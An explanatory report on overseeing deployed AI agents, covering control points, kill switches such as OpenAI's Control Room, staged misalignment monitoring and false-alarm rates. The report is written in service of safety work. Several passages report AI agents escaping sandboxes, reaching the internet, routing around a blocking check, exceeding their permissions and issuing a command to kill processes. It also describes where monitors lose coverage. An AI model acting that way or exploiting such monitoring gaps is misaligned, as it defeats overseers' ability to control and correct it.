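# Control and oversight of deployed AI systems and of the learned agents that work under them

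## What it means to oversee a deployed AI system

An AI system is deployed once someone has put it to work on real tasks, such as answering customers, screening applications or paying bills. Overseeing it means watching what it does, changing its behaviour when it acts wrongly, and taking it out of service when a change would come too late or do too little. A system that was tested before release still needs oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a system's performance can degrade over time, that it can fail in unexpected situations, and that attackers can manipulate it in ways that are hard to detect. They also stress that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them.

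Most definitions in the field combine monitoring with intervention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), divides intervention into adjusting a system's behaviour and halting it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) find that writers often conflate oversight with control, and they reserve "control" for operational work, done in advance or in real time. A workable distinction is to use "oversight" for the whole job of monitoring and intervening, and "control" only for the power to change what a system does or to stop it.

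### Model, running copy and agent

A person who orders "the AI" to stop may mean any of several things, one of which is the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and defines a model as trained parameters together with the architecture that specifies how a computer calculates with them. The parameters, usually called weights, are numbers set during training, and a model does nothing while it is only stored on a disk.

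A running copy is one execution of the model. Many copies of the same weights can run at once for many customers, and they don't always run on separate machines. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a machine may process requests from separate users in a single batch. Switching off that machine because of one user would also interrupt the others.

An agent is a model together with the software that gives it tools, accounts and memory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning. A program called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies particular tools and services. The division matters because, as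 Sun and colleagues put it, the capacity to act lies in the system and not in the model. A model can produce the words "pay €4,200 to this supplier", but money moves only if a harness converts those words into a bank instruction and has an account to draw on.

Counting agents is harder than defining them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous executions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and whether an agent remains the same agent after its weights and instructions are replaced. These questions matter in practice to an overseer because an order to stop "the payment agent" could refer to one execution, every execution of that configuration, or the underlying model. Reid and colleagues count each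 running instance, with its own context, as a distinct agent. This convention is the most useful for oversight because two instances of the same design may be doing different things at the same time.

### The parties, and the path of one payment

Suppose a firm receives 2,400 supplier invoices a day, a hundred an hour around the clock, with an average value of €500. It handles them with twenty-one agents. One, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to the other twenty, its subordinates. Eight subordinates read invoices, six match them against purchase orders and delivery notes, four approve them and two pay them.

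All twenty-one use the same model. The developer is the company that trained it. The host is a cloud company that runs the model on its computers and sells access to it. The deployer is the firm that put the model to work in its accounts department. The users are the firm's accounts clerks, who ask the system about particular invoices and deal with the ones it sets aside. The overseer is the person or body responsible for seeing, correcting and stopping the system. Here, that is the firm's finance controller, a human manager who answers to the board for the money that leaves its bank account.

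Such a firm would be somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in several industries, report that in mid-2026 organisations seldom deliberately connect agents to one another. Coding tools are the main exception. They also find that narrowly scoped agents are already turning submitted documents into structured records, which is the first step of the invoice work.

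For example, a packaging supplier e-mails the firm an invoice for €4,200. The orchestrator's harness, which runs on the firm's own computers, sends the message to the host, where a running copy of the model returns the name of a reading agent. That agent's harness sends the invoice to the host, receives the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the bank details, and writes them into the firm's records. A matching agent fetches the purchase order and the delivery note and uses the model to check whether the three documents agree. An approving agent checks the amount against a limit of €10,000, above which a clerk must decide. Finally, the model returns the text of a payment instruction to a paying agent, whose harness attaches the firm's banking credentials and sends the instruction to the bank. The bank transfers the money, and the payment appears as a line in a report that the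 controller reads the next morning.

By then the invoice has travelled from the firm to the host and back at least five times without any human handling it. The developer did nothing that day, though the way it trained the model shaped every reply. If the two paying agents share an access key, the bank's log cannot show which of them sent the €4,200. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

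European law divides the parties differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the EU's AI Act, defines a "provider" as a party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A firm that assembled its invoice system for its own use could be both. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six categories of operator, adding authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. There is no separate category for running someone else's model on one's own computers, although a host that also sells AI systems might count as a distributor.

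### Monitoring, correction and withdrawal

An overseer must be able to monitor, correct and withdraw the system. Monitoring means observing what the system does, in single cases or in aggregate. Correction means changing the system's behaviour while it stays in service, for example by lowering an approval limit or deploying a new version of the model. Withdrawal means taking the system out of service, for some users or for all.

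In the invoice case these powers lie scattered among the parties:

| Party | Can monitor | Can correct | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None of the firm's traffic | The model's behaviour, for every customer at once | The model, for every customer at once |
| Host | Number and timing of requests, not their content | Nothing of substance | The firm's access to the model |
| Firm's engineers | Every request and action of the twenty-one agents | Instructions, tools and limits of each agent | Any agent, or all of them |
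| Accounts clerk | The invoices on the clerk's own screen | The result for one invoice | Nothing |
| Finance controller | Daily report and payment log | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

A party can hold any one of these powers without the others. The controller can read the payment log but can't change anything in the system. The developer can change how all twenty-one agents read invoices by releasing a new version of the model, even if none of its staff have seen an invoice from this firm. The host can cut off the firm's access over an unpaid bill without knowing what the agents were doing or being able to make them do it better. Cutting off access doesn't stop a payment instruction that has already reached the bank.

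As that last detail shows, all three powers affect only what the system does next and cannot get money back. Chan and colleagues accordingly list "rollbacks", mechanisms for voiding or undoing an agent's actions, separately from "oversight layers", which let a person intervene in those actions.

The AI Act makes similar distinctions in its rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider builds some of the necessary measures into the system and may leave others to the deployer. An invoice system would probably fall outside the high-risk class, but the list fairly describes what overseeing any system requires. The Singapore AI Safety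 Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise has separate principles for the auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight of agents. The AI Act uses "withdrawal" differently, to mean keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and calls taking a system out of service "recall".

One person rarely holds all of these powers, and perhaps no one should. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people halt or override single outputs, as when a clerk blocks a suspicious payment. In the systemic layer, developers or engineers study behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. In the third, compliance officers enforce laws and contracts, if necessary by ordering others to retrain the model. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise allows the person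 who monitors the system to delegate the intervention to someone else. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the person monitoring dependent on someone else to act.

### Control, influence, ownership and legal responsibility

Control is easy to confuse with things that usually accompany it.

Control means being able to secure an outcome, whereas influence only makes it more likely. Suppose the controller types a message telling the orchestrator to make no more payments today. The orchestrator will probably pass the instruction on, and the payments will probably stop. This is influence, even if it has worked before, because the paying agents still hold valid banking credentials, and whether they use them depends on how a model responds to the message. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a convincing instruction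 to stop is worth little if the agent can still use its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. It also recommends including agents that work as a team, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what several can do together. The controller has only influence until the firm passes such a drill or revokes the credentials.

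Ownership of an AI system is a legal matter, and the owner may not be the one who controls it. The invoice firm owns neither the weights nor the computers that run them, but it decides from hour to hour what its agents may do. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the firm had downloaded such a model and run it on its own machines, the developer might still own the rights in it and might even forbid this use in its licence. The developer could sue, but it could not see the agents, correct them or switch them off, because the firm's copy would no longer depend on anything the developer runs.

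The gap between control and responsibility is the one most likely to hurt somebody. For example, a controller who is answerable for a firm's payments sees in the log, at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, that the system is paying some invoices twice. The firm's rules allow her to order a stop, but only the engineers can revoke the paying agents' credentials, and the engineer on call does not answer until five. In those three hours she cannot prevent the system from paying another 300 invoices, worth about €150,000, some of them duplicates.

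According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The controller lacked only causal power. Gaube and colleagues regard arrangements like hers as the most serious failure of oversight design, since they create an illusion of human control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The study also warns that unclear responsibilities can turn overseers into scapegoats.

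Moral responsibility, on the usual view, requires both a causal contribution and sufficient understanding. Legal responsibility does not always require them, and it must fall on somebody other than the agent, because agents are not legal persons. Chan and colleagues suggest that the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them might each bear part of it. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* interprets Article 25 of the Act, under which a party can take on another's role and duties, as a way of making accountability follow control. Courts have to match liability to control case by case. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application built on an underlying model, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers because it found that components of their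 application had drawn the material out of the model.

A legal remedy can also change an AI service without changing the model behind it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that the data may by then have been embedded in the model's weights, where a remedy aimed at the service would not remove it.

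Whether the finance controller can stop a bad payment therefore depends on more than her job title. It depends on where the system is controlled, which may be at the bank connection, in the harness, at the host or with the developer. It also depends on other people and companies, because she needs their cooperation both to learn of a fault and to end it. Finally, it depends on whether she is trying to control a component whose response to each command someone has written down or an agent whose response comes from training.

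## Control points: where a system can be seen, changed or stopped

The invoice firm could stop a bad payment at the bank connection, in the software that drives the paying agents, or at the host that runs the model. Each of these is a control point, meaning a place that every action of some class must pass through and where a party can observe, alter or refuse it. The bank connection is a control point for payments because no agent can move the firm's money without it. A clerk who checks fifty of the day's 2,400 invoices doesn't have a control point, because the other 2,350 never reach her. The finance controller's morning report isn't one either, because although it lists every payment, it does so only after the bank has made them.

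Some control points give only part of this power. The host, for instance, can refuse the firm's requests but can't correct them.

### Judging a control point

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that passes through the control point, and the figure means little unless we know which activity it counts. Each invoice leads to at least five requests to the model, so 2,400 invoices a day produce at least 12,000 requests, of which about 2,400 concern payment. The bank connection therefore covers all of the firm's payments but at most a fifth of what its agents do. It is a good place to catch a duplicate payment, but it does not help when a reading agent writes the wrong bank details into the records.

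A control point may cover only some of the routes into a system, and such gaps are easy to overlook. On 18 November 2025, one of OpenAI's networking providers rolled out a faulty configuration that kept some users out of ChatGPT's website for about three hours. The mobile apps and the developer API continued to work (OpenAI, 2025). Someone who had deliberately blocked that route to stop ChatGPT would have left the apps and the API running.

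A control point's granularity is the smallest unit it can act on separately. The host can act only on the firm's whole account, so it can't stop one paying agent without stopping all twenty-one. The bank could act on a single paying agent, but only if each one had its own access key.

A control point may also offer a choice about what happens to work in progress. *Control Channel*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to steering AI evaluations while they run, lists separate commands for cancelling, pausing and "draining" a task. Draining lets the items already under way finish but starts no new ones. If an engineer at the invoice firm cancels a paying agent after it has sent an instruction to the bank but before it has updated the records, a paid invoice will look unpaid, and the system may pay it again after a restart. Draining avoids this, but it also lets payments already under way go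 through, even though they may be the reason for the stop.

Stopping delay is the time from the start of unwanted behaviour to its end, which includes the time to detect the behaviour, decide to stop it and carry out the stop. Multiplying this delay by the rate at which the system acts gives the number of actions it takes before the stop takes effect. A control point that can only refuse actions shortens the time needed to carry out a stop, but not the time needed to detect the behaviour or decide to stop it.

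A control point is independent to the extent that the system it controls can't affect how it works. The firm's €10,000 approval limit could be set in the approving agent's instructions, in its harness or in the bank's settings for the account. The agent may misread an instruction, and it might alter the harness if it has access to the files. It can't change the bank's settings unless its credentials allow it.

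In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, escaped their isolated environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on such isolation alone. It now restricts what a model may do inside its environment, separates that environment from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. As a test, it also has its strongest models try to break out.

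Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each fail against one attempt in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together against one attempt in a thousand. If a single administrator's password opens all three, that figure can be as high as one in ten. Independence is also the hardest property to establish, because a passed test shows only that the models tried so far didn't get through. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

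Finally, the control point may break. If it fails closed, it lets nothing through until someone repairs it, and if it fails open, it lets everything through. If all the firm's agents send their requests through a program that works 99.9% of the time, it will be out of order for nearly nine hours a year. If it fails closed, the firm will handle about 880 invoices late. If it fails open, the agents will handle those invoices while nobody can observe or refuse their requests, and anyone who wants to escape control will have a reason to break the program. Late invoices cost little, so the firm should choose to fail closed. The choice is harder where a sudden stop can injure someone, as it might in a system that regulates a patient's medication.

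### The possible places

A system can be controlled at any point between the model's weights and the outside world. The table lists these points in that order. One of them is a "gateway", a single program through which the deployer routes all its agents' requests and actions.

| Place | Who acts there | Smallest unit | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | One version of the model | Copies in other hands |
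| Computers that generate output | Host | One customer or one job | Anything that needs no further output |
| Developer's interface | Developer | One customer or one request | Customers who reach the model through another host |
| Deployer's gateway | Deployer's engineers | One agent or one action | Agents with a way round the gateway |
| Tools and accounts | Deployer, or a supplier such as a bank | One credential or one transaction | Everything done without that tool |
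| Network | Whoever runs the network | One machine or address | Everything that stays inside the network |

Control points near the model's weights reach the most users, but the party acting there knows the least about each one. Suppose a model working for a firm writes "pay €4,200 to this supplier". The host handles this text as one reply among millions. The bank handles it as a transaction with a payee and an amount, and could compare it with last week's. Only the firm's gateway can check the payment against the purchase order and the delivery note. A host that tried to block wrong payments would therefore block many correct ones. The gateway could block them more accurately, but it would protect only that firm.

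The invoice firm buys access through a cloud host, so its requests never reach the developer's own interface. To get a control point that covers all twenty-one agents and can still single out one of them, the firm has to build a gateway and make sure that no agent holds a credential that would let it bypass the gateway.

Some engineers want controls in the hardware as well as the software. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued at a conference in 2025 that safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware will work correctly and that someone can shut the system down. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that he called for real-time kill switches built into AI clusters. His point was that a software stop works only as long as the hardware beneath it does, not that shutdown had become impossible. However, a hardware switch would normally affect other customers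 too, since they share machines.

### Structured access and published weights

A developer can sell the use of a model, usually over the internet, while keeping the weights on computers it controls. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes this arrangement as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving safe uses open. The developer must restrict what users do with the model and prevent them from removing the restrictions by modifying the model or taking it apart. Keeping the weights serves the second purpose, because customers who only send and receive text have no copy of the model to modify. An early example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the company offered from 2020 through an interface and not as a download.

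Structured access makes the interface a control point for every use of the model. The developer can refuse a single customer, add a filter overnight or replace the model for everyone, but this control lasts only as long as nobody else has the weights.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't block requests to downloaded copies, because they run without going through the developer. Deleting the original file doesn't affect those copies. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and the people who gain most from the fault have the least reason to do so. Anyone with the weights and some computing power can also train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing harmful requests. A leak or theft has the same effects. A developer that starts with structured access can still publish the weights later, but it can't undo publication.

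This is a good argument for delay where a model's capabilities are still uncertain. It doesn't prove that weights should stay closed, which depends on whether developers ought to hold this power over everyone else's systems. The other control points also remain after publication. If the invoice firm ran a downloaded model on its own machines, it would take over the host's role and keep its harnesses, gateway and banking credentials, so it would control its own agents at least as well as before. But people outside the firm could no longer turn to the developer if the firm misused the model. In practice some upstream control often remains, because large models need expensive computers and many users of published weights rent those computers from a hosting company that can cut them off.

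### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's control point, announced on 9 November 2026, is the most fully described of those at the computers that generate output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work running on the company's research infrastructure and stops it when safety or security concerns arise. The system connects three things: the research job; the inference engine, which runs a model on specialised chips to generate output; and the Control Room service, which keeps the list of jobs permitted to run.

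When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. The code sends this identifier to the inference engine with every request for output. The engine checks the identifier with Control Room and generates output only if the job still has permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough.

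To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program sends Control Room an order with the identifier, and the service marks the job as stopped. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the job's own code keeps running and can still request output, but the engine refuses each request. Without a model to plan the next step, an agent's harness can do little except wait.

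Each order applies to one job, across all the models and engines that job uses. Other researchers' jobs can continue on the same machines. If several agents share one job's identifier, an order to stop that job stops them all.

OpenAI puts the maximum delay at 35 seconds. On its own page, it measures this from the decision to intervene. More exact wording, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, measures it from when Control Room receives the instruction to when further progress is impossible. This excludes any time between the decision and someone typing in the instruction.

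The delay comes from caching, which means storing a recent answer for reuse. Suppose a job makes 1,000 requests a second. Checking each one separately would take 35,000 queries to Control Room in 35 seconds, but an engine that stores an approval for that long needs to send only one. As a result, a job stopped just after an approval is stored can continue until that approval expires. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay, which would require either far more checking or a way to cancel stored answers immediately.

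Control Room fails closed, meaning that if the service goes down, the engines reject all requests until it returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this holds whether the cause is a fault or an attacker, and that at launch it applied to research on the most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days. Failing closed is easier to accept in research than in a public service because an outage delays the company's own experiments rather than its customers. OpenAI uses separate tools to take down models in its public services, and Raj reports that the company considers that infrastructure already more centralised.

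OpenAI put the stop in the engines rather than in the research code, which researchers write in many places and change often. A stop in the research code would have let an engineer save each job's work neatly before ending it, but it would need rewriting for every new experiment, and one team's mistake would leave that team's job without a working stop. The engines share a small number of uniform code paths, so one check there has wide coverage. It also doesn't rely on code that has gone wrong to shut itself down. Coverage still depends on every model running through those engines, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

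Control Room relies on a monitor or a person to notice the behaviour and send the order. Like any stop, it cannot undo what has already happened, and it cannot halt a process that needs no more output from the model. If one of the invoice firm's agents had written and started a program to pay 500 suppliers, cutting off the model would leave the program running, and the firm could stop the payments only at the bank connection. OpenAI's research agents can also write and run programs, so the company still needs the restrictions on their environments and network.

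The 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent results on how the system performs under different conditions, and no count of the jobs it has stopped or of the stops that followed false alerts. The design is sound in principle, but people outside OpenAI can't yet judge how reliable it is.

### Where the time goes

In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its models exploited a configuration error during training and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after that.

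The last column compares these times by the number of invoices the firm's system would pay in each, assuming that an agent acts once every 10 seconds.

| Interval | Length | Actions, one every 10 seconds | Invoices, 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in September | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 90 | Up to 25 |
| From alert to start of review | 3 minutes | 18 | 5 |
| From review to manual stop | About 2.5 hours | About 900 | About 250 |
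| Control Room, from order to stop | At most 35 seconds | 3 or 4 | About 1 |

The last two rows differ by nearly 900 actions, but Control Room would have prevented that many only if the responder had given the order at once. The two and a half hours cover both deciding and executing, and Control Room shortens only the execution. If the responder takes two hours to decide, 720 actions will still go through.

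In August 2026, OpenAI said that teams should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false positive. Under that rule, the September run should have paused about two hours sooner than it did.

If everyone had followed the rule and Control Room had been in place, the longest delay would have been 15 minutes for detection, 30 minutes for the decision and 35 seconds for execution, enough time for about 274 actions. Eliminating the 35-second delay would prevent three or four of those actions. Letting a monitor send the stop order directly, which the system allows, would prevent more. But each false alarm would then stop a legitimate job, so this is wise only to the extent that the monitor is accurate and a needless stop does little harm.

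The faster harm arrives, the less delay is tolerable. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its newer monitors, and an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, so even a manual stop two and a half hours after the alert would have come in time. The result is encouraging, but the test favored the monitors, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after that incident and knew what the recording contained. The invoice firm has no such margin, because a wrong payment does damage as soon as the bank executes it.

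If the firm's controller relies on her daily report, a fault that begins at a random moment will go unnoticed for twelve hours on average, while the system handles about 1,200 invoices. On the Sunday morning of the duplicate payments, though, nearly all of the three-hour delay was in execution, because she had to wait for the engineer. A switch at the bank connection that she could use herself would have cut that wait to minutes, but a better monitor would not have shortened it.

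The commentator Alex Goryachev argues that a shutdown plan becomes a control when a firm can say who may stop an agent outside business hours and when somebody last tested the whole procedure. The invoice firm could name its controller but has no test date to give, and one rehearsal on a Sunday night would have revealed the problem.

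## Monitoring from the centre

Someone has to notice a bad payment before anyone can stop it. Developers and hosts are at the centre of the supply chain and receive requests from many customers, so they can make comparisons that no single customer can. The deployer has only its own requests, but it knows what each one is for.

### What each party can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how little a developer may learn from its customers' requests. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from the interface through which thousands of customers run their own agents. It analysed each call with the accompanying instructions and conversation, but couldn't reliably link separate requests into one session. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether a customer's staff checked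 an agent's work afterwards. It believes that many apparent thefts of data were tests.

Anthropic learned more from Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it could follow whole sessions from start to finish. But those sessions covered only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

The invoice firm, by contrast, knows why it is paying a supplier, what the supplier delivered and whether the money left the account, but only for its own 2,400 invoices a day. If a fraudster sends one false invoice to each of 300 firms, each firm sees a single unfamiliar supplier. A developer whose model reads the invoices for all 300 could notice the same bank account recurring. This is the best argument for monitoring from the centre, but such monitoring would not currently help the invoice firm, because its requests go only to the cloud host, which doesn't read them.

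Other faults can't be seen from the centre even when every request arrives there. Suppose the packaging supplier sends an invoice for €4,200 on Monday and the firm pays it. On Thursday a new bookkeeper there sends the same bill again under a different number. The reading agent copies the details correctly. The matching agent finds a purchase order and a delivery note that agree with the invoice, the amount is below the €10,000 limit, and the paying agent sends the money to the right account. Every request is normal, and the payment is wrong only because the firm has already paid for those boxes.

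A developer that received Thursday's requests would find nothing odd in them and might be unable to connect them with Monday's. The bank could see two payments of €4,200 to one supplier three days apart, but a firm that buys packaging every week makes many such payments. Only the firm can establish that it paid twice for one delivery. To do so, it has to compare payments with deliveries over weeks, because each invoice is in order on its own.

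### Single actions and whole runs

A run is everything an agent or a team of agents does on one task, from the first instruction to the end. The duplicate payment spans two runs, but other faults are visible within one. Suppose an agent records a €27,000 invoice as three invoices of €9,000. Each entry looks plausible and each approval is within the rules, yet the firm pays €27,000 that no clerk has approved. A monitor can detect the split if it checks the whole run, but not if it checks one action at a time.

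OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post some results only on the company's internal Slack, but the instructions in the benchmark it was working on called for public posting. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions. In another case an automatic check blocked an action, and the model achieved the same result through steps that the check did not recognise. OpenAI concluded that safeguards must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

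The company paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models retained instructions less well in longer runs, so it trained this one to retain them. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole run in real time and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue. Finally, the company made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

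OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and it cautions that the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour, because its output is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay without incident may therefore mean only that the model behaved better that time.

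The missed cases included one in which the model used looser permissions than its task required, and another in which it explored machines it had no good reason to enter. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every process it could, but the command timed out first. If OpenAI rated that case by the damage done, the rating understates how serious the monitor's miss was.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pause but argues that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. This is a strong objection to relying on tests made from old failures, since a model can pass them all and then fail in a new way. It is weaker against run-level monitoring, which can in principle catch new tricks. But the replay used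 familiar failures, so it can't show how well the monitor catches new ones.

### What monitoring costs and how much it covers

Monitoring whole runs is expensive if a capable model has to read everything that another model does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company saves money by checking in stages. The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal calculations while it generates text. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets these probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. Human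 responders are the last stage. Training runs of the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, and that the overhead depends heavily on the workload. If a company monitored half of its inference at that rate, its total inference computing would rise by 10%. The invoice firm makes at least 12,000 requests a day, and monitoring them all at the same rate would take as much computing as another 2,400 requests.

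A weaker monitor would be cheaper but might catch less. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gave agents an extra task alongside an ordinary one and had another model look for signs of the extra task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. If a firm upgrades its agents but keeps its old monitor, the monitor may therefore become less accurate.

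Outsiders have estimated how much of OpenAI's own agent activity its monitoring could reach. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, begun on 21 July, in which one researcher from each of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the system from inside the company. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5, or on models at least as powerful, was "eligible" for monitoring.

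The figure leaves out customers' traffic and anything done by weaker models. Eligible traffic is traffic the system is meant to examine, but a monitor may not have examined it, or may have examined it and missed the fault. The ineligible share could be anywhere from 6% to 25%. If a monitor examined all the eligible traffic and caught 90% of the harmful runs in it, it would catch between 68% and 85% of all harmful runs, provided that harm was no more common in the ineligible traffic.

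OpenAI has extended its monitoring since 21 July, the date to which the estimate applies. By the end of October, the monitoring covered all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In November OpenAI said that it monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. These are the company's own descriptions, and "most" could still leave many settings unmonitored.

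### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a monitor with full coverage has trouble with harm that is very rare. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are genuine, known as the monitor's precision, is then

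9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours a day, which would occupy eleven people on eight-hour shifts. On average, a reviewer would find one genuine case in every nine hours of reviewing.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught all 10 harmful runs, still only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine, because nearly all of them would come from the 999,990 harmless runs. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the developer would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 111,000 harmless runs.

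The same monitor would work well for the invoice firm, because the firm is looking for something much more common. If one invoice in a thousand is a duplicate, the firm receives 2.4 a day. The monitor would catch about 2.2 of them and wrongly flag about 2.4 other invoices. Nearly half of its alarms would be correct, and a clerk could review all the alarms in 23 minutes.

Adding a second check only for runs that the first check flags greatly changes the developer's figures. The table compares a single check with two such arrangements, using invented error rates.

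| Arrangement | Harmful runs caught, of 10 | False alarms reaching people | Precision | Daily review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| The same check, then a second that keeps 90% of genuine alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 4.8 hours |
| A looser first check (catches 99%, with 2% false alarms), then a stricter second (keeps 95%, dismisses 99.9%) | 9.4 | 20 | 32% | 2.5 hours |

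The second arrangement would need one reviewer instead of eleven, but it would miss nearly twice as many harmful runs, 1.9 a day instead of 1. The third does better on every measure in the table, so it makes sense for OpenAI to tolerate false alarms at its first stage. However, the second check then has to examine about 20,000 runs a day and dismiss all but one in a thousand of the false alarms it receives. These are harder to dismiss than ordinary runs because they have already looked suspicious to the first stage.

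Neither check can catch a harmful run that the first one passed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore takes a random 5% of the activity its probes have cleared and sends it for further review. The single check in the table misses one harmful run a day, so such a sample would include a missed run about once every 20 days. That is far too seldom to prevent much harm, but over several months it would give the developer an idea of how much its first check was missing.

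### How closely people watch

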